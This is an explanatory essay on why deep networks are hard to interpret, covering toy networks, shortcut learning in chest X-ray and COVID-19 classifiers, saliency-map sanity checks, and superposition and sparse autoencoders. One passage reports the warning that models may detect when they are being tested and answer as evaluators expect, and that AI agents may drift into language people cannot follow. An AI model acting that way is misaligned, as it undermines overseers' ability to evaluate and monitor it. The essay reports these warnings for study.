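# Why deep networks are hard to understand, and the search for interpretable, robust methods that need fewer labels

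## What opacity, training choices and labelled data mean

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer fits a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples. Most current systems that recognise images, transcribe speech or generate text work this way. Critics complain that nobody can readily say why a network gives a particular answer, that its behaviour depends on training choices that an accuracy score does not reveal, and that deep learning has needed large amounts of hand-labelled data. To judge these complaints or the proposed remedies, a reader needs to know roughly what a network computes and how training produces it.

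### What a network computes

A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes a whole network as nested functions, one per layer, and defines depth as the number of these functions. The layers before the output layer are called hidden layers.

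Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and ask for an output of 1 when exactly one input is on. Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, uses this task to show why the nonlinearity matters, since a weighted sum alone always fails at it. Suppose y = a·x1 + b·x2 + c. Both inputs off must give 0, so c is 0. Either input alone must give 1, so a and b are both 1. But then both inputs together give 2, where the answer should be 0. Two hidden units repair this:

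h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Cinar and Gaussier (2017) credit the example in their lecture slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, to the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. With some thought, a reader can work out that h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 responds only when both are on, and the output subtracts 2 from the count in that case.

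If we multiply h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, we get h1 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2), y = 0.1·h1 − 2·h2, which gives the same output as before for every input. This works for any ReLU unit and any positive factor α, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the infinite set of weight settings reachable this way a "scale orbit". Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged. Some networks have further redundancies of this sort. In experiments on untrained networks, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) found in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that these become more likely as depth grows and less likely as layers widen.

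Every number in the small network is visible, but the rule can't be read from any single weight. The weight on h1 can be 1 or 0.1, depending on how one writes the same function. This can mislead anyone who measures the inside of a network. Over the four inputs, the variance of h1 is 0.5 and that of h2 is about 0.19, which makes h1 look more important. Multiplying h2 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises its variance to 18.75, which reverses the ranking without changing the function. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on shrinking networks by removing units, proves that multiplying the variance by the square of the outgoing weight avoids this problem. That product is 0.5 for h1 and 0.75 for h2, however one scales them.

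### How training sets the weights

In practice, training sets the weights. It starts from random weights and a set of examples, each with a label, which is the correct answer and usually comes from a person. Here the labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, for instance by adding up the squared errors. Back-propagation then calculates how fast the loss would change as each weight increased. These rates make up the gradient, and gradient descent uses them to move each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

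Suppose everything in the small network is right except the weight from h2 to the output, which is −1 instead of −2. With both inputs on, the output is 1, the label is 0 and the squared error is 1. The gradient for this weight is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.2 to −1.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to −2. With a step size of 1, the weight alternates between −3 and −1 and never reaches −2.

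Hyperparameters are settings that somebody chooses before training and that the data do not determine, such as the step size, or learning rate, and the number of layers. Another choice is the random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order in which examples arrive. Changing the seed generally produces different weights, even when the procedure and data stay the same.

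Some of those differences are harmless rescalings, but others change what the network computes. For example, a second network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), also outputs 1 when exactly one input is on and agrees with the first network on all four examples. But when both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. None of the labelled examples covers that input, so the labels give no basis for choosing between the two networks.

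The usual check will not reveal the disagreement either. Developers hold back some examples as a test set and report accuracy on those. Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that this reasoning assumes the test examples are a random sample from the same source as the training examples. A high score is then good evidence of how a network will perform on more data from that source, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

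### Running the arithmetic and grasping it

The image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012 had 60 million parameters (weights and biases) and 650,000 units, according to the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) in *Deep Learning*. Later networks have billions of parameters. A computer can easily do the arithmetic, which is the same kind as in the small example, but a reader can no longer just look at a unit and see what it does, as we could see that h1 was counting. Somebody would have to work out what each of the 650,000 units does and then how they combine. The units may not have simple interpretations, for instance if a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap (the superposition hypothesis).

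Duede points out that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can inspect every weight, but that in general nobody can translate the resulting expression into statements about the thing it models. Duede borrows three terms from the philosopher Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, fathomable to the extent that a person can see straight away how it gets from inputs to outputs, and intelligible if a person can in principle decipher the relations inside it. A very large collection of decision trees can be intelligible branch by branch but unfathomable as a whole. A deep network is tractable but, on Duede's account, neither fathomable nor intelligible.

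Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which much of the later literature follows, sorts transparency by what one is trying to understand. Simulatability concerns whether a person can work through the entire model's calculation. Decomposability concerns whether each part has a meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. The small network passes the first two tests easily. Later work uses the third term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny, a test that any network with published weights would seem to pass. The philosopher Creel, whom Duede also discusses, uses it to mean knowing which high-level rules turn input into output. Deep networks fail that test, so two people can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about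 whether it is transparent.

Opacity also depends on the observer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to trust the result. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, builds on this definition to distinguish three kinds of opacity. In shallow opacity, a bank customer may get no reasons for a refused credit card although the bank could find them out, which has more to do with power than with technology. In standard or "black box" opacity, the process is opaque to experts too. In deep opacity, no expert could remove the opacity even with the best efforts. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, suggests that much opacity depends on whether following the steps is worth the time, and notes that physicists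 have long relied on inscrutable computer simulations. People's minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense.

Duede argues that whether a network's opacity matters depends on how its output is used. For example, mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. Its accuracy was about 0.78, where chance would give 0.25, so some connection probably existed. By measuring how sensitive the network's loss was to each input, they narrowed the search to three geometric quantities and framed a conjecture around them. The network's opacity did no harm, because the justification of the final result does not rest on the network. In medical diagnosis, however, the output is itself the basis for a decision, and a doctor who cannot say why the system chose it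 has little to offer in its support beyond the system's past record. Duede's argument seems right, but it applies only to uses in which somebody can check the answer by independent means.

There are two ways to address a network's opacity. Researchers can build an interpretable model, whose workings a person can follow, or keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. In *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe how such a map could reveal that a polar-bear detector responds to snow. They also report tests in which some saliency methods produced maps much like a tracing of the image's edges, whatever the model or data.

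Fan and colleagues argue that every post-hoc explanation is somewhat wrong, because a completely accurate one would be the original model. Taken literally, this is too strong, since "exactly one input is on" is a short explanation of the small network and is correct for all four inputs in the table. But it is easy to check only because there are four inputs. Nobody can check every possible photograph, so when a network takes photographs as input, nobody knows where the explanation and the network differ. Some researchers conclude that black boxes should not be used for high-stakes decisions.

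### The complaint in 2018 and in 2026

Marcus's 2018 essay summarises the case against deep learning at the time. It lists ten concerns, three of which are relevant here.

One concern is that deep learning needs a lot of data. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can say at once whether they have any, whereas the 2012 image classifier needed about a million labelled examples to learn roughly a thousand categories. A second concern is opacity. Marcus observed that developers can identify a parameter only by its location in the network, not by a meaningful name, though he thought it unclear how much this would matter in the long run. A third is brittleness. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

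Marcus traces much of this to one weakness he demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to output the same binary number they were given, using only even numbers as examples. The networks handled new even numbers well, but when given 15, they returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example had 1 as its last digit.

Parts of Marcus's essay are now out of date. He wrote that no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences with anything like human accuracy. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to find the main logical step in a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős, which mathematicians then verified. But greater ability does not make a system easier to understand. Discussing another proof found by AI, Schliesser remarks that there is currently no way to recover how the system reached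 it.

The complaint about data has changed more, because it did not separate examples from labels. Marcus already mentioned networks that learn by predicting the next frame of a video. This is called self-supervised learning, and it needs no human labels because the video itself supplies the correct answer. He objected that it still needed a lot of data, which is fair, but unlabelled data often cost much less than a specialist's time.

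In 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL restated the worry about opacity for language models and the systems built on them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they expect opacity to grow in two ways. Operational opacity arises as AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding even while the results stay visible. Interactional opacity may arise if AI agents that communicate with one another drift away from language that people can follow. Horvitz and West also warn that models may come to recognise when they are being tested and give the answers evaluators expect, which would make test scores even weaker evidence of behaviour in use. They consider partial understanding useful if it catches risks early,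 even if people do not understand every parameter.

This demand is more modest than full transparency, and we can apply it to particular systems by asking three questions. Can a person find out why the system gave an answer, and check that the explanation is true of the system? Does a good test score indicate how the system will behave on other data, or after another training run with a different seed? How many hand-made labels did the result require? Fan and colleagues cite a reason to hope that one method might help with more than one of these problems. Networks trained for robustness, on inputs that researchers had deliberately altered to cause errors, also gave more accurate saliency maps. However, this training does not reduce the number of labels needed.

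## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

A chest X-ray depends on the patient's lungs, but also on the machine, the technician and the software that stored the image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how much these other factors matter for a network that detects pneumonia. They collected 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. They trained networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new patients from the same hospitals and others. For pneumonia detection, they used Indiana's X-rays only for testing.

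The networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights across an image to detect a pattern wherever it appears. Each had about 7 million parameters.

Zech and colleagues report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

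| Training hospital | New patients, same hospital(s) | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on their patients combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's, about the same as the single-hospital networks. So the second hospital's data made the network no better at picking out the sick patients within either hospital. The higher combined score comes from pairs in which one patient was at Mount Sinai and the other at NIH.

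Those pairs are easy because about 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH's. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and its AUC was 0.861. We can check this roughly. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test set are from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays are from NIH. So in 73% of random pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and the rule gets all of these right. In another 25% both patients are from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. Adding 73% and half of 25% gives about 0.86.

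Part of the gap in rates is probably due to the patients, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels may also have contributed. At both hospitals, software generated them from the radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted a report as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Using software saved a great deal of hand-labelling, but it may also have made the hospital a better predictor of the label.

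### Recognising the hospital

A network can exploit the gap only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into a grid of 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

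Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, without error across 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). The two departments had bought scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, so that air appeared white.

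This shows only that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, because the network that identified the hospital was separate from the one that detected pneumonia. To get better evidence that pneumonia detectors use this information, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

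| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. As the rates moved apart, the home score rose and the Indiana score fell. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1, but the rise in the home scores is much too large to be due to chance.

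The network scored higher in Indiana, at 0.815, than within either of its training hospitals. The original drop from 0.931 therefore does not mean that it got worse there, because 0.931 had never measured its ability to find pneumonia.

### Why training favours a shortcut

Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with what the model is meant to detect. We can see why training picks it up by working out how it affects the loss. Zech and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for each X-ray is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer.

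Suppose that early in training a network has learned only the overall rate of pneumonia, and outputs 10% for every X-ray from the two hospitals. Its average loss is then about 0.33. Then suppose a few units respond to the metal token, or to anything else that differs between the hospitals, and shift the output to 34% for Mount Sinai and 1% for NIH. The average loss falls by a third, to about 0.22, even though the network still has no information about the patients' lungs.

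Gradient descent therefore strengthens the connections from those units. The calculation treats a cue in the lungs the same way as a cue in the corner of the image. The hospital cue is probably easier to learn, since a token looks much the same in thousands of images, while pneumonia can be a faint shadow that varies from patient to patient. Training then reduces the loss further by finding real signs of disease. It clearly found some here, since otherwise the scores within each hospital would have been 0.5. But the weights on the hospital cue remain, because removing them would raise the loss.

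An ordinary test does not reveal this shortcut, because the test examples come from the same pool as the training examples. About 34% of the Mount Sinai test X-rays also have a pneumonia label, so the cue is just as useful there. The same is true of the examples that developers use to decide when to stop training. Both checks protect against overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. But a shortcut works well on new examples too, as long as they come from the same hospitals.

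The cue's effect at another hospital depends on how it varies there. If it raises every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking of patients does not change, so the AUC does not change either, but the probabilities are wrong, and so is any cut-off that developers chose elsewhere. Zech and colleagues found that networks trained at NIH gave badly scaled probabilities at Mount Sinai, and vice versa. If the cue varies within the new hospital, for example because it has two types of scanner, the cue moves patients up or down the ranking for no medical reason.

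### COVID-19 detectors

COVID-19 classifiers were a more extreme case. In 2020 many groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. As in the published work, the positive examples, 408 X-rays, came from a public collection of images taken from journal figures and websites. The negative examples were the 112,120 X-rays from NIH.

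In Zech's data the hospital was a good clue to the label, but here the source predicted the label perfectly, because every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another. A network could therefore bring its training loss close to zero by recognising the collection, without using any sign of disease. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding.

DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same two collections. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain it was 0.76, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A network trained on the Spanish data transferred worse, with an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish X-rays and 0.70 on the American ones. The researchers had expected it to do better because its positive and negative images came from one region. But the negative images came from a single hospital and the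 positive ones from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap, so network size did not explain it. Another possibility was that the positive images from journals showed obvious disease, while many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the team counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team audited hundreds of networks because the same training procedure can produce networks that behave differently.

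The faulty models probably harmed few patients. Imaging Technology News reports that several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought that doctors rarely or never used the models clinically, since they had a laboratory test.

Developers can sometimes train a network to avoid a cue they already know about. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) does this for the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front, which often depends on how ill the patient is. The paper uses adversarial training to make the pneumonia classifier's output independent of the beam direction, which improved accuracy at outside hospitals. But the method would fail if applied to the source of the images in the COVID-19 data. Source and disease coincide exactly in that data, so an output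 independent of the source would also be independent of the disease.

### What a saliency map can reveal

Could somebody have found these shortcuts by asking for an explanation? The usual tool is a saliency map, and the simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a class, such as pneumonia, and x is the list of pixel values, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Back-propagation can calculate this in the same way as it calculates the gradient for the weights.

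The small network from the previous section detects whether exactly one input is on. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is −1 for each, so raising either one lowers the output. When the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, the second hidden unit is inactive and the gradient is +1 for each. Both gradient maps are correct, but each describes the network only very close to one input.

Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the gradient to measure how strongly each grid affects the score, adds the grids together with those weights, and stretches the result over the image. In Zech's networks the grids were 7 × 7 and the images 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The resulting map can highlight a corner of the image but is too coarse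 to show the outline of a marker.

Saliency maps did help DeGrave and colleagues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left-right markers, arrows that a journal had added to a figure, and the edges of the image. To check whether the markers mattered, the team swapped them between images. Giving one positive X-ray the marker from a negative one cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The network still classified the image as positive because it had been so confident before the swap. The team also trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones. It changed the markers and borders but also made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, so the data did contain genuine signs of disease alongside the shortcuts.

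A marker is easy to find because it occupies one place, but other shortcuts are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one type of shortcut, so if one of them can separate positive from negative X-rays, that shortcut is present. The paper reports that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections put together by medical professionals. If a network used the contrast of the lung region, a saliency map could highlight the lungs, which a doctor would find reassuring. Zech and colleagues discovered the inverted colours in the emergency department X-rays only by looking through the images.

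### Do the maps depend on the network?

A more basic worry is that a saliency map might show the outline of whatever is in the picture and contain no information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down, and recalculated the map at each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal.

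Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network was randomised. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map from a fully random network as from a trained one. Some other methods gave mixed results. For example, when the gradient was multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, although the signs of the values were scrambled. Anyone who judged these maps by eye could easily have missed the scrambling. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

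They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training set but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if those pixels were the evidence for the answer.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a good map should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by this test. One objection is to how the test measures change. A common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B includes the factor

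(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. So a method can do well simply because its maps are noisy, and gradient maps are known to be noisy.

They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake surface, no upper layers, trained or random, can make the output depend on that patch, so an accurate map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. We should therefore expect some similarity between the two maps even when they are faithful. In tests that blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient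 methods, the reverse of the ranking by Adebayo and colleagues.

Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these images.

Binder's argument about the lower layers seems right, but it cannot by itself explain why Guided Backpropagation gave the same map when every layer was random. Still, a map that stays the same when every layer is randomised is no evidence of what the network learned from its task. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is correct, because pure noise would also pass.

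Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, asked two radiologists to outline ten types of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group to mark the most representative point of each. They then checked how often that point, or the brightest point of a saliency map, fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the radiologists'. It was significantly lower for seven of the ten findings and higher for none. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's AUC was 0.969, yet the map's brightest point was on the device only 36% of the time.

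Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a miss may occur because Grad-CAM put the evidence in the wrong place or because the network used something outside the radiologist's outline. If the network used a shortcut, a map that agreed with the radiologist would be misleading. These results are therefore a good reason for doctors not to use the maps to locate lesions, but they are weaker evidence on whether developers can use the maps to find shortcuts.

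### Validation or explanation

Several critics conclude that medicine should rely on testing rather than explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex London describes a standard under which a system, or the expert who relies on it, must show how a recommendation follows from causal knowledge of the domain. London argues that medicine itself often falls short of this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they were justified because it worked. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also hold that thorough validation matters more than explanations of individual decisions. Boris Babic and colleagues go further and argue that explanations can do harm. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they think a rationale produced after the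 fact gives users a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding".

The aspirin comparison is good, but an aspirin tablet is the same in New York and Valencia, whereas a network's input changes with the scanner. A trial of the network at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about results at another than a drug trial would be. London could reply that this is a reason to test at more hospitals, as Zech and colleagues recommend.

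Some shortcuts hold at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled with this condition show the tube. A network that detects tubes could score well anywhere, but it would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Similarly, DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well in new hospitals as in old ones. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, part of the score at new hospitals could come from recognising sex. They therefore regard explanation as a prerequisite for clinical use.

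Testing on collapsed lungs without tubes, and on men and women separately, would catch these failures, but somebody has to think of tubes first. Explanations are useful here because they can suggest tests that nobody had considered. They do not need to be very accurate for this purpose, since a developer who investigates a highlighted marker that turns out to be irrelevant loses little time. DeGrave and colleagues provide a good example. They used a map to identify markers as a possible problem, then exchanged the markers to establish whether the classifier relied on them.

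Showing the same map to a doctor as a reason to believe a diagnosis is harder to defend, because the doctor cannot run the experiment. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve a clinician's working understanding of a system, raise the accuracy of clinician and system together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Whether accuracy rises has to be tested, and the result may well differ between a map that points to a fracture and one that covers half a lung. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, finds the arguments against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but not the arguments against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

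In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote starts from what explanations are for, and argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it prevents a model from working in new places or prevents doctors and machines from making good decisions together. Grote compares post-hoc explanation with reliance on a track record and with models that are interpretable by design, such as a network that grades named findings before it gives a diagnosis. This framing seems right because it makes clear that neither a track record at the training hospital nor a convincing saliency map shows that a model will work elsewhere.

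Shortcuts remain a problem in medical imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a 2025 paper, identifies shortcut learning as a major reason so few models from the first year of the pandemic were fit for clinical use. It adds that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data do not necessarily help. It proposes software that checks large collections of X-rays before training and flags images for a person to review. The paper does not measure how often the models now in hospitals rely on shortcuts. But models can still learn them, because any cue that predicts the label lowers the loss, whatever its source.

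## A neuron for cats and cars, and whether single neurons can be read

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network used as evidence, but not what the network computed from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn this by studying what the parts of a network do, and the most obvious part to start with is a single neuron. In the small network described earlier, one hidden unit counted the inputs that were on, and the other responded only when both were on. If the neurons of a large network had functions this clear, a person could understand the network one neuron at a time.

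In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. They found detectors for edges and curves in its early layers, and for things such as floppy ears and wheels in its later ones. They could trace how the network built a car detector from wheel and window detectors. Many neurons looked mysterious at first but usually turned out to have a simple explanation. Neuron 4e:55, unit 55 in a late layer called 4e, seemed to be an exception, because it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

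Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to read. If a neuron in the next layer has a large positive weight from 4e:55, nobody can tell from the weight alone whether the later neuron uses 4e:55's response to cats or to cars.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is anything about the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. To fit them all, the network gives features overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

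Three features and two neurons are enough to show how it works. Give each feature a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across the two neurons, and space the directions 120 degrees apart:

v1 = (1, 0)
v2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
v3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature, it multiplies the two stored numbers by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only one feature is active, reading it gives 1, while reading any other feature gives −0.5 before ReLU, which is the overlap between the two directions.

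| Active features | Stored numbers | Feature 1 reads | Feature 2 reads | Feature 3 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU turns the unwanted −0.5 into zero, and the network recovers all three values exactly. When two are active, each reduces the other's output to 0.5, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

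So the arrangement helps only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, and we measure the total squared error. A network that gives two features a neuron each and ignores the third has an average error of p. The triangle's average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is on a tenth of the time, the triangle's error is 0.0165 and the other network's is 0.1, so the triangle is about six times better. If each is on half the time, the triangle is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. With more features, a network can also mistake a combination of two for a different one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes five concepts packed into two neurons, where a network that activated "dog" and "heart" together might decode the result as "apple".

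We could rotate the triangle by any angle without changing the read-outs, but each neuron would then respond to a different mixture of features. If real networks work this way, the mixture in 4e:55 is an accident, and comparing cats with cars will not explain it. However, *Toy Models of Superposition* studied tiny networks and says it is very unclear how far the results extend to real ones.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are orthogonal, so two neurons can represent both without interference. Yet each neuron responds to both features.

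### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store its features in superposition, researchers have to recover the directions before they can read anything. Their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Let x be the list of activations in a layer. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list f of feature values, and then turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

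f = ReLU(W·(x − b) + c)
x̂ = V·f + b
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

The autoencoder learns W, V, b and c during training, while λ is a hyperparameter. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with few features. Training needs no labels, because the activations are both the input and the target output.

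In the triangle example, the penalty is lower for the right directions. Take x = (−0.5, 0.87), which is the second feature on its own. An autoencoder with features along the triangle's three directions reconstructs x with one feature of value 1. An autoencoder with four features, pointing up, down, left and right, also reconstructs x perfectly, but needs 0.5 of the left feature and 0.87 of the up feature. The penalty is λ in the first case and 1.37λ in the second, so training pushes the features towards the triangle's directions.

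Developers usually fix the length of each column of V. Otherwise the autoencoder could divide every feature value by 10 and multiply V by 10, which would cut the penalty to a tenth without changing the output. This is the same kind of rescaling we met in ReLU networks. Even with fixed lengths, the penalty still distorts the feature values. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives the feature a value of 0.9 instead of 1.

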